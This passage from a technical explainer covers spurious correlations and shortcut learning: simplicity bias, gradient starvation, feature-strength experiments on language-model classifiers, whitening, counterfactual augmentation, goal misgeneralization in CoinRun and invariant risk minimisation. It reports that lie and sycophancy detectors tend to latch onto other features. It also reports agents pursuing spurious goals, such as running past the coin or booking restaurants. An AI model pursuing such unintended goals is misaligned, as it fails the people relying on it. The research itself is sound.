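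Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and $d-2$ noise features. After training, the network's weights on the linear feature are roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on the slab feature, even when the gap between the classes is much narrower along the linear feature.

Networks can prefer a simpler feature even when it is less accurate. In another dataset, the linear feature was noisy and could predict only 95% of labels, while each of the 7-slab features could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the linear feature alone and made errors on about 5% of test examples. These datasets are artificial, and the contrast between their simple and complex features is unusually sharp, so they don't show how extreme simplicity bias usually is.

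### Gradient starvation

One explanation for this behaviour is that the first feature a network learns removes the pressure to learn any other. Let $m$ be the log-odds that a network gives to the correct label. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, and the size of the correction that an example makes to the weights is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

which is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. At $m=0$ this factor is 0.5. Once a fast feature has raised $m$ to 5, it is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The factor applies to every feature in the example, so the slower feature now receives 75 times less correction as well. Conflict examples escape this, because the fast feature makes $m$ negative there and the factor rises towards 1. A complete correlation has no such examples.

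*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a related effect, in which frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, made it precise. They studied networks so wide that the output is approximately a linear function of the weights, and decomposed the output into separate directions, which they treat as features. Each direction $j$ has a singular value $s_j$, which measures how strongly the data drive it, and a response $z_j^*$, which measures how much of it the trained network uses. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

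$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)}<0,$$

so that making $i$ stronger leaves the network with less of $j$. They proved that this happens whenever two features are coupled in the data in a particular way and one has a larger singular value than the other.

One illustration is a book of chess games in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network that learns to follow the arrows stops making errors, so it gets no training signal to learn chess, even though the page contains all the information it would need.

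### Availability and equal cues

Simplicity in the sense of Shah and colleagues is hard to measure for a photograph's background or the tone of a text. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann et al., 2023) uses a broader notion, availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature from its input, and distinguishes it from predictivity, which is how well the feature predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues varied the two independently in artificial data and found that a network could rely on a highly available feature over a more predictive one. According to their theory, this bias is inevitable for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, but not for a linear network. They also found that common vision networks relied on non-core features in natural images more than the features' predictivity would justify.

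When all features predict the label equally well, availability alone determines which one the model learns. Scimeca and colleagues set up this situation with two image collections, one of simple shapes and one of faces, and compared fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks. All three favoured the features in a similar order. Colour was a strong cue for the shapes. No single feature dominated for the faces, but the networks tended to favour ethnicity over gender, and gender over age. The researchers suggest that the networks were responding to skin colour, which would connect the two results. If age had been the intended feature, all three architectures would have learned another feature instead, so switching between them would not have helped.

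Availability depends partly on the training data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how well a shortcut predicted the label and found that measured availability rose with the correlation. The measure can also miss a feature. On Waterbirds, one shortcut that networks learned early hid a second shortcut that they learned later than the intended feature.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied how long a network takes to learn the intended feature. They trained it on artificial yes-or-no functions whose complexity they could set, with an unlimited supply of new examples. A simpler or more strongly correlated spurious feature delayed learning of the intended one, and even a spurious feature of nearly the same complexity caused a delay. But when conflict examples made up as little as 1% of the data, the network eventually learned the intended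 function perfectly. It also kept the spurious feature, in a largely separate group of neurons. If the correlation is complete, the data contain no conflict examples to drive this recovery.

### A proof for the XOR problem

Most of the theory up to this point simplified the network or the training procedure. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a nonlinear two-layer network under ordinary gradient training from start to finish. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is

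$$y=-x_1x_2,$$

which is $+1$ if the first two numbers differ and $-1$ if they are the same. The third number, $x_3$, is the spurious feature and equals the label on a share $1-\lambda$ of the examples.

Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ has any correlation with the label on its own. A network can only learn the intended rule by combining them, whereas $x_3$ is useful immediately. The proof follows the weights through several phases:

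1. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on $x_3$ takes the sign that makes it helpful.
2. That weight then grows exponentially and overtakes all the others.
3. The network becomes confident on the majority examples, which slows all further learning and keeps the intended feature small.

At the end of training, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group as $d$ grows, even when there is enough data for the same kind of network to learn the intended rule without the spurious feature.

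The result requires the minority share $\lambda$ to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as the inputs get longer. A complete correlation is the limiting case. For a constant minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the intended rule without forgetting the spurious one. This agrees with what Qiu and colleagues observed.

### Feature strength in a language model

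Experiments from 2026 tested the same question on text, and the code and language example was one of many cases. The researchers defined 37 yes-or-no features. Some described style or content, such as whether a passage is in Spanish, hedges its claims, gives harmful advice or contains a lie. Others were mechanical, such as a planted nonsense string, capital letters throughout, or "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits. The 37 features make 666 pairs, and for 663 of them all four combinations of present and absent were possible. The researchers trained models on each of these 663 pairs in both directions, for example on Spanish code against English prose and then on English code against Spanish prose, which gave 1,326 contests.

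One language model wrote most of the passages, and a second checked that each belonged in its cell. The researchers turned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, into a classifier in two main ways. Fine-tuning adjusted all its weights so that it answered with one of two letters. Probing left the weights unchanged and trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations, averaged over the passage.

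For each contest they took the log-odds in favour of feature $A$ on each conflict cell and averaged the two, which corresponds to $\alpha-\beta$ above. They then looked for one number per feature, its feature strength, such that

$$D_{AB}\approx s_A-s_B,$$

where $D_{AB}$ is the averaged log-odds. This works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. With hypothetical strengths of 8 for language, 3 for code and $-4$ for lying, a classifier would follow language over code by 5 nats and code over lying by 7.

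To test the predictions, the researchers left out one pair at a time and estimated the strengths from the others. The feature with the higher strength won in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. The results were also consistent across pairs. When $A$ beat $B$ and $B$ beat $C$, $A$ also beat $C$ in 98.4% of cases for fine-tuning and 99.7% for probes.

Language and leetspeak, which affect a whole passage, were among the strongest features, and the fine-tuned classifier for code and prose followed language. Lying, sycophancy, harmfulness and the writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. A lie detector would therefore learn most other features that coincide with lying in its training data, instead of lying itself. Making the lies more blatant helped only a little. One classifier, trained on emotional lies and unemotional truths, was given an unemotional passage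 claiming that an emperor had installed clockwork engines under the Atlantic to drive the tides. It grouped the passage with the unemotional truths at odds of about 270 to 1. Across features, making the losing feature more intense moved fine-tuned models by 3.7 nats on average and probes by only 0.22.

Rankings were similar in other models. On 100 pairs, the rank correlation with four other language models was 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning, so a developer could use a small model to forecast what a larger one will learn. The correlation between probes and fine-tuning was lower, at 0.63. In a 27-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning gave more strength to all the safety-related features, especially harmfulness.

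Some results can't be explained by giving each feature a single strength score. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to every input and used neither feature. Retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned. For a few pairs, the result also depended on the direction of the correlation. A model fine-tuned to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one fine-tuned to distinguish confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. Probes and fine-tuning agreed less closely with six features and six classes than with two of each.

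The researchers urge caution. A human designed the experiments and wrote them up, but an automated AI system did most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author rates the project's rigour as slightly below that of an interim report by research trainees. He or she thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being right. The greatest concern is that the generated passages may be flawed, because the author checked only a sample. Agreement between models does little to rule this out, because a flaw in the passages would affect every model tested on them. The researchers also tried counterexamples and prompts that name the intended feature, both of which add information that the original labels lack.

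### Why a linear probe follows the larger feature

For probes, a short calculation explains most of these results. Suppose that changing feature $A$ from one value to the other moves the average activation by a vector $d_A$, that changing feature $B$ moves it by $d_B$, and that the two effects add up. With $\mu$ as the centre of the grid, the four cells have these average activations:

| | $B$ present | $B$ absent |
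|---|---|---|
| **$A$ present** | $\mu+\tfrac12(d_A+d_B)$ | $\mu+\tfrac12(d_A-d_B)$ |
| **$A$ absent** | $\mu-\tfrac12(d_A-d_B)$ | $\mu-\tfrac12(d_A+d_B)$ |

The training data fill the top left and bottom right cells. A simple probe draws a line between the averages of the two classes, in the direction

$$w=d_A+d_B,$$

and scores a new activation $h$ by $w\cdot(h-\mu)$. On the conflict cell where only $A$ is present, the score is

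$$\tfrac12(d_A+d_B)\cdot(d_A-d_B)=\tfrac12\left(|d_A|^2-|d_B|^2\right).$$

The terms containing $d_A\cdot d_B$ cancel, so the probe follows the feature with the longer vector. A positive score means it follows $A$. The other conflict cell has the same score with the opposite sign, so the probe follows the same feature there.

Let $A$ be code, with $d_A=(2,0)$, and $B$ be Spanish, with $d_B=(1,3)$. The squared lengths are 4 and 10, and $w=(3,3)$. The probe's scores are then:

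- Spanish code: $(3,3)\cdot(1.5,1.5)=9$, so "code".
- English prose: $-9$, so "prose".
- English code: $(3,3)\cdot(0.5,-1.5)=-3$, so "prose".
- Spanish prose: $+3$, so "code".

The probe is right on the training cells by a wide margin and wrong on both conflict cells.

One number per feature is also enough for a probe because the score on a conflict cell is a difference between two terms, each of which depends on a single feature. Training in the other direction changes $w$ to $d_A-d_B$ but gives the same result on the new conflict cells, which fits the finding that reversals between the two directions occurred almost only in fine-tuning. The calculation is exact for a classifier that picks the nearest class average and approximate for a strongly regularised logistic regression, the kind of probe used in the experiments. It also assumes that the features' effects on the activations add, which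 isn't always true. Even so, the measured size of the activation difference predicted feature strength well for probes. It predicted feature strength less well for fine-tuning, where a nonsense string that appears once in a passage had far more influence than its small effect on the averaged activations would suggest.

More data can't correct a model's preference for a feature that varies more. Suppose the intended feature varies by one unit, the spurious feature varies by three, and both match the label perfectly. A linear regression with any penalty on large weights then gets 90% of its output from the spurious feature, because the two contribute in the proportion $3^2:1^2$, however small the penalty or large the sample. Vlontzos and colleagues give formulas for a different case, in which the two features are uncorrelated and each predicts part of the outcome. In that case, if the penalty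 is small, how much each feature varies has almost no effect on the weights, so the more predictive feature has more influence. They also tested models that learn from a table of labelled examples supplied with the question. When the spurious signal was the stronger predictor, more examples increased the models' relative reliance on it by up to 1.74 times.

### Changing what the learner prefers

If a learner prefers large or simple features, a developer might try to remove that preference. For linear probes, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, do this by transforming the activations before training. In ordinary activations some directions vary much more than others. Write $\lambda_k$ for the variance along direction $k$ and $v_k$ for how much the classifier uses that direction, after adjusting for its scale.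 The usual penalty on large weights then equals

$$\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

The probe incurs a twenty-fifth of the penalty for using a direction with a variance of 25 as for equal use of one with a variance of 1, so it favours directions with high variance. Whitening rescales the data so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated, which makes the penalty the same for every direction. Whitening doesn't require group labels or knowledge of the spurious feature.

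On Waterbirds, whitening raised a probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over untreated activations. It also beat standardisation, which rescales each coordinate but leaves the correlations between them, by 23.6 points. Whitening helped significantly on CelebA too, but not on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues point out that their method assumes that simple features are the spurious ones. Negation words, the spurious feature in MultiNLI, may not be simple in this sense, and a classifier may need them to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

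All three benchmarks include minority examples, which can determine which rule the model learns once whitening has removed the preference for large features. Holstege and colleagues also derive how much weight a whitened probe gives each feature in an artificial dataset with two equally noisy features and many irrelevant ones. Their formulas require an incomplete correlation, but we can take the limit as it becomes complete. With the noise level from their simulations, the scale-adjusted weights compare as follows.

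| Training examples on which the spurious feature matches the label | Weight on the intended feature, relative to the spurious one |
|---|---|
| 90% | 46 |
| 99% | 5.1 |
| 99.9% | 1.4 |
| 100% (limit) | 1 |

In the limit, the two features have equal weight and cancel out on conflict examples, so the whitened probe performs at chance on them. This is better than following the wrong feature every time, but if the intended feature was the larger one, whitening makes a working classifier worse.

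Pezeshki and colleagues proposed an earlier method of this kind for whole networks, called spectral decoupling. It replaces the penalty on large weights with a penalty on confident outputs, so that the first feature a network learns doesn't keep it from learning the others. Holstege and colleagues show that, for a linear model on centred data, the basic version of spectral decoupling is equivalent to whitening with an ordinary penalty. In Colored MNIST, colour predicted the labels better than shape did during training, but its relationship to the labels was reversed at test time. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy there from 23.7% to 68.4%, and it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.4% to 83.2%. The networks trained on Colored MNIST still learned colour, but they were less confident in it, so the digit's shape could outweigh it. Both training sets contained conflict examples, and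 Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings for Colored MNIST using the test data, which they say isn't valid in general.

A developer can also change which feature a probe learns by attaching it to a different layer. In the feature-strength experiments, language was strong in the early and late layers but much weaker in the middle ones. A middle layer might therefore suit a probe meant to detect code, but not one meant to detect Spanish from the same passages and labels. Whitening, spectral decoupling and any change of architecture likewise favour some kind of feature whatever the labels mean, so each helps only if the intended feature is of that kind. A developer can check this by running the conflict-cell test on each version, but to choose between them she has to specify which answers on the conflict cells are correct.

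## Adding examples that separate the features

The most direct way to specify the correct answers on the conflict cells is to add labeled conflict examples to the training data. In principle, a single one rules out the language rule, and one from each conflict cell leaves only the code rule among the original four. But a network can represent many other rules. For example, a rule that goes by language except on those two examples also fits every label.

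### Why a network may keep the spurious rule

A linear classifier shows when memorising the exceptions is easier than learning the intended rule. Suppose the intended feature takes the values $+a$ and $-a$, the spurious feature takes the values $+b$ and $-b$, and each passage also has a peculiarity of size $r$ that no other passage shares, such as an odd variable name. Suppose also that the majority groups are large and that there are $k$ conflict examples. With enough training, the classifier approaches the smallest weights that classify every example correctly with a margin of at least 1.

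On a majority example, let $u$ be the part of that margin that comes from the intended feature and $1-u$ the part that comes from the spurious one. On a conflict example the two features oppose each other and contribute $2u-1$, so the peculiarity has to supply the missing $2(1-u)$. The sum of the squared weights is then

$$\frac{u^2}{a^2}+\frac{(1-u)^2}{b^2}+\frac{4k(1-u)^2}{r^2},$$

and it is smallest when

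$$\frac{u}{1-u}=\frac{a^2}{b^2}+\frac{4ka^2}{r^2}.$$

Let $a=1$, $b=3$ and $r=10$. Without conflict examples, $u$ is 0.10. One conflict example raises it only to 0.13. The classifier gets that example right because of its peculiarity, but it still sorts every new conflict example by the spurious feature. It switches to the intended feature once $u$ exceeds one half, which requires

$$k>\frac{r^2}{4}\left(\frac1{a^2}-\frac1{b^2}\right)\approx 22.$$

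The size of the majority groups doesn't appear in this formula, so about two dozen conflict examples have the same effect among ten thousand passages as among a hundred thousand. Copies of one conflict example count only once, because they share the same peculiarity. Deep networks are more complicated, but the large networks in the CelebA reweighting experiments failed in a similar way.

Memorisation also interferes with methods such as LfF, which train a biased model to find the conflict examples. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) calls this a fundamental problem, because a biased model that has memorised the conflict examples no longer gets them wrong. It instead trains the biased model on synthetic images in which the spurious feature always matches the label.

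### Counterexamples in the feature-strength experiments

The feature-strength experiments on language models tested two ways of adding conflict examples. In both, the researchers treated the weaker feature of each pair as the intended one, so the new labels went against the feature the classifier already relied on more.

They first added some passages from both conflict cells to the training set. As in the calculation above, the effect for both fine-tuning and probes depended on the number of these counterexamples, not their fraction of the set.

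They also tried adding one whole conflict cell and testing on the other. In the running example, this would mean training on Spanish code, English prose and English code, then testing on Spanish prose. The three training cells rule out the language rule, but not the rule that labels text as code if it is either code or Spanish. In the log-odds model $s=b+\alpha c+\beta l$, a classifier with $\alpha=2$, $\beta=3$ and $b=2$ scores $+7$ on Spanish code, $-3$ on English prose and $+1$ on English code, so it classifies all three correctly. But it scores $+3$ on Spanish prose and misclassifies it as code.

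Across the 663 pairs, the third cell moved nearly every classifier towards the intended feature by 10 to 20 nats. A nat is one unit of natural log-odds, so 10 nats multiply the odds by about 22,000. The classifiers recovered the fourth cell in 69% of cases, but failed systematically when the spurious feature was stronger than the intended one by more than about 12.7 nats, or odds of roughly 330,000 to 1.

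Most of the failures involved safety-related behaviours such as lying. When the spurious feature was leetspeak, which alters the whole text, adding the third cell made almost no difference. Someone training a lie detector should therefore try to supply both conflict cells, which are lies without the spurious feature and true statements with it.

### Collecting examples and editing them by hand

If the source occasionally produces conflict examples, the developer can search for them. At a rate of one in a thousand, someone would have to judge about 24,000 passages to find two dozen, unless she can pick out the likely ones first. If the source never produces any, she has to get them elsewhere, and the new source may differ in other ways. For example, English code from a single software project might always begin with the same licence notice. A network could then learn to classify by language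 except when the notice is present.

Editing existing inputs avoids much of this difficulty, because most of the text stays the same. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) introduced this approach as "counterfactually augmented data" in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to rewrite positive film reviews as negative ones and the reverse, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. If a positive review of a romantic film is rewritten as a negative one, the word "romantic" occurs once with each label and no longer predicts either.

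The workers also edited sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI, where the first sentence is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. They spent about five minutes on each review and four on each sentence. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per verification, $10,778 in total. They rejected about 2% of the revised reviews and discarded about 9% of the inference data. At $0.15 per judgement, the search through 24,000 passages would cost $3,600, while two dozen edits would cost less than $20 before checking. Editing is therefore much cheaper when conflict examples are rare, as long as ordinary workers can do it, but an X-ray of an untreated collapsed lung would be much harder to produce this way.

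The table gives the percentage accuracy of four kinds of classifier on revised reviews. Naive Bayes and the support vector machine (SVM) use word counts. The Bi-LSTM is a recurrent network, and BERT is a language model pretrained on a large body of text.

| Training reviews | Naive Bayes | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 47.3 | 51.0 | 55.7 | 82.2 |
| 3,400 original | 48.2 | 54.3 | 59.6 | 86.1 |
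| 19,000 original | 42.8 | 60.9 | 68.0 | 88.3 |
| 1,700 original, 1,700 revised | 91.2 | 87.3 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| 19,000 original, 1,700 revised | 48.4 | 76.2 | 79.5 | 93.9 |

Adding 1,700 revised reviews helped every classifier far more than adding ten times as many originals. The last row has the same revised reviews as the row above, but they make up a smaller fraction of the training set. Naive Bayes loses nearly all the benefit there because it estimates how often each word occurs with each label, so a large number of originals outweighs the revisions. BERT loses only about one point. These results complicate the finding that only the number of counterexamples matters. The number may matter more than the fraction for models that can fit each example individually, and less for models that average over the whole dataset.

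Some of the improvement may come from models learning how the crowd workers write, since the same workers wrote the test revisions. Kaushik and colleagues therefore also tested on product reviews, tweets and business reviews from other sites. In 14 of 15 comparisons, models trained on the mixed set did better than models trained on the same number of original examples. For example, BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

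### How edits introduce new spurious features

Editing an example can leave traces, and Kaushik and colleagues raised the concern that a classifier might detect revised examples and treat them differently. They trained BERT to tell revised film reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On the natural language inference data, BERT's accuracy was close to that of always guessing the larger class, so the traces there were weaker.

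In their data, both labels have originals and revisions, so a trace of editing doesn't predict the label by itself. With a complete correlation, the trace can do more harm. Suppose the developer makes English code by translating the comments in her Spanish code, and Spanish prose by translating her English prose. The translated passages are then exactly her conflict examples. A classifier that classifies by language, but reverses its answer when a text reads like a translation, will fit all four cells and still fail on English code written by an English speaker. She can make this less likely by translating some of the original passages into another language and back, so that every cell contains translated text.

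Edits can also remove the influence of intended features that they leave unchanged. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give the example of a premise in which two children are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "the two children are eating something" follows from it, and a worker can make it a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Every word the worker leaves alone now occurs with both labels. This removes the influence of irrelevant words, but also of "two", which another worker could have changed to "three" for the same effect. Joshi and He proved for a simple linear model that if the edits cover too few of the intended features, training on them gives worse results than training without them.

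Joshi and He then sorted edits into six types, such as inserting words, replacing words and changing numbers, and trained a language model on one type at a time. The model trained on insertions was 79.3% accurate on other insertions, but 67.8% on replaced words and 55.0% on added or removed negations. A model trained on the same number of unedited examples reached 74.9%, 75.2% and 69.3% on the three tests. Including more types of edit in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on a different inference dataset. If the developer's conflict examples are all short Python functions, the classifier may therefore learn to recognise Python functions instead of code in general.

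Edits can strengthen the correlation they are meant to break. Workers who needed a contradiction often added "not" or "no", so in the edited data an even larger share of hypotheses with a negation word were contradictions. On examples that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, models trained on the edited data scored 49.6% and 55.7% on two test sets, compared with 57.5% and 63.3% for models trained on unedited data.

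The benefit of edited data also shrank as alternatives improved. On the natural language inference task, edited data helped only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples. RoBERTa, which was trained on more text than BERT, scored 73.8% on the different dataset with unedited examples and 70.0% with edited ones. But in both of these datasets, the spurious feature only imperfectly predicts the labels. Additional unedited examples can help there because some of them conflict with the spurious feature, whereas the developer's own source has no such examples.

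### Generating examples with language and image models

Language models can now do much of the editing. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) starts from the two-word phrases that predict a label most strongly. A language model edits the premise slightly to change the label, several other models check the result, and people inspect the new validation set. *CoBA* (2025) extends this kind of editing to counter several biases at once.

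*UNMASK* (2026) also uses language models to look for the spurious feature. One model reads batches of training examples without their labels and lists surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a test that a computer can run on any text. Another model then edits examples to check whether the classifier depends on the pattern. The first model needs information about the task to decide which patterns are unnecessary, and that information distinguishes the intended feature from the spurious one when both predict the labels equally well.

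Generated edits can change more than they should. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a language model to create training examples for reward models, which score a language model's answers. Each edit is meant to improve or degrade an answer in a single respect, such as accuracy, but may also change other properties, such as length. The method therefore adds pairs of answers that differ in these other properties but are equally good for the question, and labels them as ties.

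For images, the generator has to be trained on data from outside the training set. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) measures the majority groups' share in both the dataset and a generator's output. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) notes that diffusion models, the standard kind of image generator, learn the joint distribution of conditions and images from their training data and so reproduce its spurious correlations. If a generator is trained only on landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, it has no examples from which to learn what a landbird on water should look like.

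A general-purpose generator has seen many other combinations. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, use one as follows:

1. Find a text token that best describes the part of the image that should determine the label, such as the bird.
2. Use a segmentation method guided by language, together with a diffusion model, to combine this part with elements from images of other classes.
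3. Discard unsuitable images, using the predictions of the ERM-trained model and scores for how much each part of an image contributed to them.
4. Retrain the model on the original and generated images.

The text guidance specifies that the bird matters and the background doesn't. Filtering is less reliable when the correlation is complete. If the ERM model has learned only the background, its scores can't show whether a generated image contains the right kind of bird, so a person or an independent model should check a sample of the images.

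### Moving the coin in CoinRun

In reinforcement learning, a conflict example is a situation where the intended goal and the spurious one require different actions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, created such situations in CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places after training, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end.

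They then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin, and higher percentages reduced it further. But 2% can still be a large number of levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with a pool of almost 100 million training levels, 2% of which would be almost two million.

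In their replication, they varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. When they placed it at random within the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. They moved the coin in steps of 10% of the level's length, so it was probably away from the end in about two-thirds of these levels. Langosco and colleagues had moved it in far fewer levels, but to any position. Both changes worked, so the training levels didn't need to cover every position.

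The same approach was less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to that corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

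CoinRun also had more than two matching features, because the coin, the end wall and the direction "right" all led to the same place. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 trials. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had therefore learned different spurious features. Putting the coin in the middle of the level separates the intended goal from both, even if the developer has thought of only one.

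An agent learns less reliably from a conflict example than a classifier does. A labelled passage always comes with its answer, whereas a misplaced coin produces a reward only if the agent reaches it. Shah, Varma and colleagues show that an agent can encounter the relevant evidence and still learn the wrong goal. In one of their games, the agent gains reward for collecting apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on games of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them. In longer games they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, although shields had never earned them a reward. Training on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, fixed this.

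Anticipating which situations to include is harder. Shah, Varma and colleagues describe a hypothetical scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic. Its user always met friends in restaurants, so the assistant might learn to book restaurants rather than to follow her preferences. Nobody would have thought to add examples from a pandemic, because all the training data came from a time without one.

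### Features that mislead but are still necessary

Conflict examples are easiest to use when the spurious feature is irrelevant to the answer. For instance, translating the comments in a passage of code doesn't change the fact that it is code. In language inference, however, negation can change the answer. "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise that the differential adds up to a large sum over time, but removing "not" removes the contradiction. A model will make mistakes if it ignores "not" or if it always answers "contradiction" when the word appears.

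Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish the two cases with two probabilities. Let $x_i$ be a feature's value, $y$ a label, and $Y(\cdot)$ the label that an example would have after a change to the feature. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes when someone replaces the feature:

$$\mathrm{PN}=\Pr\left[\,Y(X_i\neq x_i)\neq y \mid X_i=x_i,\ Y=y\,\right].$$

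The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature produces the label in an example that had neither:

$$\mathrm{PS}=\Pr\left[\,Y(X_i=x_i)=y \mid X_i\neq x_i,\ Y\neq y\,\right].$$

A director's name in a film review is irrelevant to whether the review is positive, and it has low probabilities of both necessity and sufficiency. Negation and word overlap have a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency. For example, a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words often follows from it, and replacing one of those words usually changes the answer, but "the actor paid the doctor" doesn't follow from "the doctor paid the actor".

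Balancing the data affects irrelevant features differently from features like word overlap. Joshi and colleagues compared the two, using a pair of exclamation marks added to some examples as the irrelevant feature. For each feature, they split the examples into two groups, balanced the labels within each group, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other. A model trained on examples with the exclamation marks did about equally well on examples without them. A model trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially when the hypothesis did follow from the premise, even though overlap had not predicted the label in its training data. High-overlap and low-overlap examples require different knowledge. A high-overlap example may only require knowing that "whole week" and "entire week" mean the same, while a low-overlap one may require knowing that northern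 Canada is cold.

Balancing also leaves the necessary feature in the model's internal representation. Joshi and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could recover each feature, with higher values meaning easier recovery. Balancing reduced the value for exclamation marks from 47.6 to 10.2, while the value for overlap went from 3.5 to 3.6. Removing exclamation marks from the representation had little effect on task accuracy, but removing overlap reduced it sharply because the model needed overlap in combination with other features.

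With a necessary feature, the measured size of the problem depends on which conflict examples the developer tests. On high-overlap examples where the hypothesis didn't follow from the premise, RoBERTa got 93.6% right in the ordinary validation data but 56.2% right in HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on overlap. The HANS examples involve passives and words such as "probably", which are rare in the training data, so some of the errors may reflect unfamiliar grammar instead of reliance on overlap. A developer who adds conflict examples for negation or overlap therefore needs to include many of the constructions in which the feature changes the answer, as well as examples in which it doesn't.

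## Using data from several environments

In a noisy tie, the conflict examples support both features equally, but a record of where each example came from can break the tie. Suppose the developer collects her passages from two archives, and language matches the label more often in one than in the other, while code matches it equally often in both. She then has a reason to prefer code, because a relationship that differs between the two archives is likely to differ again where she uses the model.

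Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turn this reasoning into a training method in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. They imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with 80% of the cows standing on green pasture in one country and 90% in the other. Grass predicts "cow" in both countries, but not equally well, whereas a cow's shape identifies it in either. Each country is an environment, which is a part of the training data collected under its own conditions and marked as separate. The invariance principle is to prefer the feature whose relation to the label stays the same in every environment. Checking this requires a record of which environment each example came from, which developers usually destroy by shuffling their data before training.

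### From causal prediction to a training objective

The principle comes from research on causal inference. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced invariant causal prediction (ICP) in 2016, reasoning that a quantity keeps its relation to its direct causes when other parts of the system change. As Arjovsky and colleagues describe it, ICP searches for a set of input variables whose regression errors have the same distribution in every environment. The original method assumes a linear model, and the number of possible sets doubles with each variable, so 20 variables give about a million sets. The method also needs variables that could plausibly be causes, which rules out individual pixels.

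Requiring equal error distributions can be too strict. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$Y=X_1+\text{noise},\qquad X_2=Y+\text{noise}.$$

Both $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in $X_2$ always has a variance of 1. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. A regression on $X_2$ alone gives 0.952 and 0.976, and the coefficients of a regression on both variables also change. Only the regression on the cause, $X_1$, has a stable coefficient, but ICP would reject it because the variance of its errors differs between the environments.

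Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) compares the best predictors instead of their errors. It divides a model into a representation $\Phi$, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier $w$, which turns those features into a prediction. With $R^e$ as the average loss in environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every } e.$$

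The sum favours accuracy. The constraint requires one classifier to be the best possible for these features in every environment. Without the sum, a representation that discards the whole input could satisfy the constraint.

This problem is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1:

$$\min_\Phi\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

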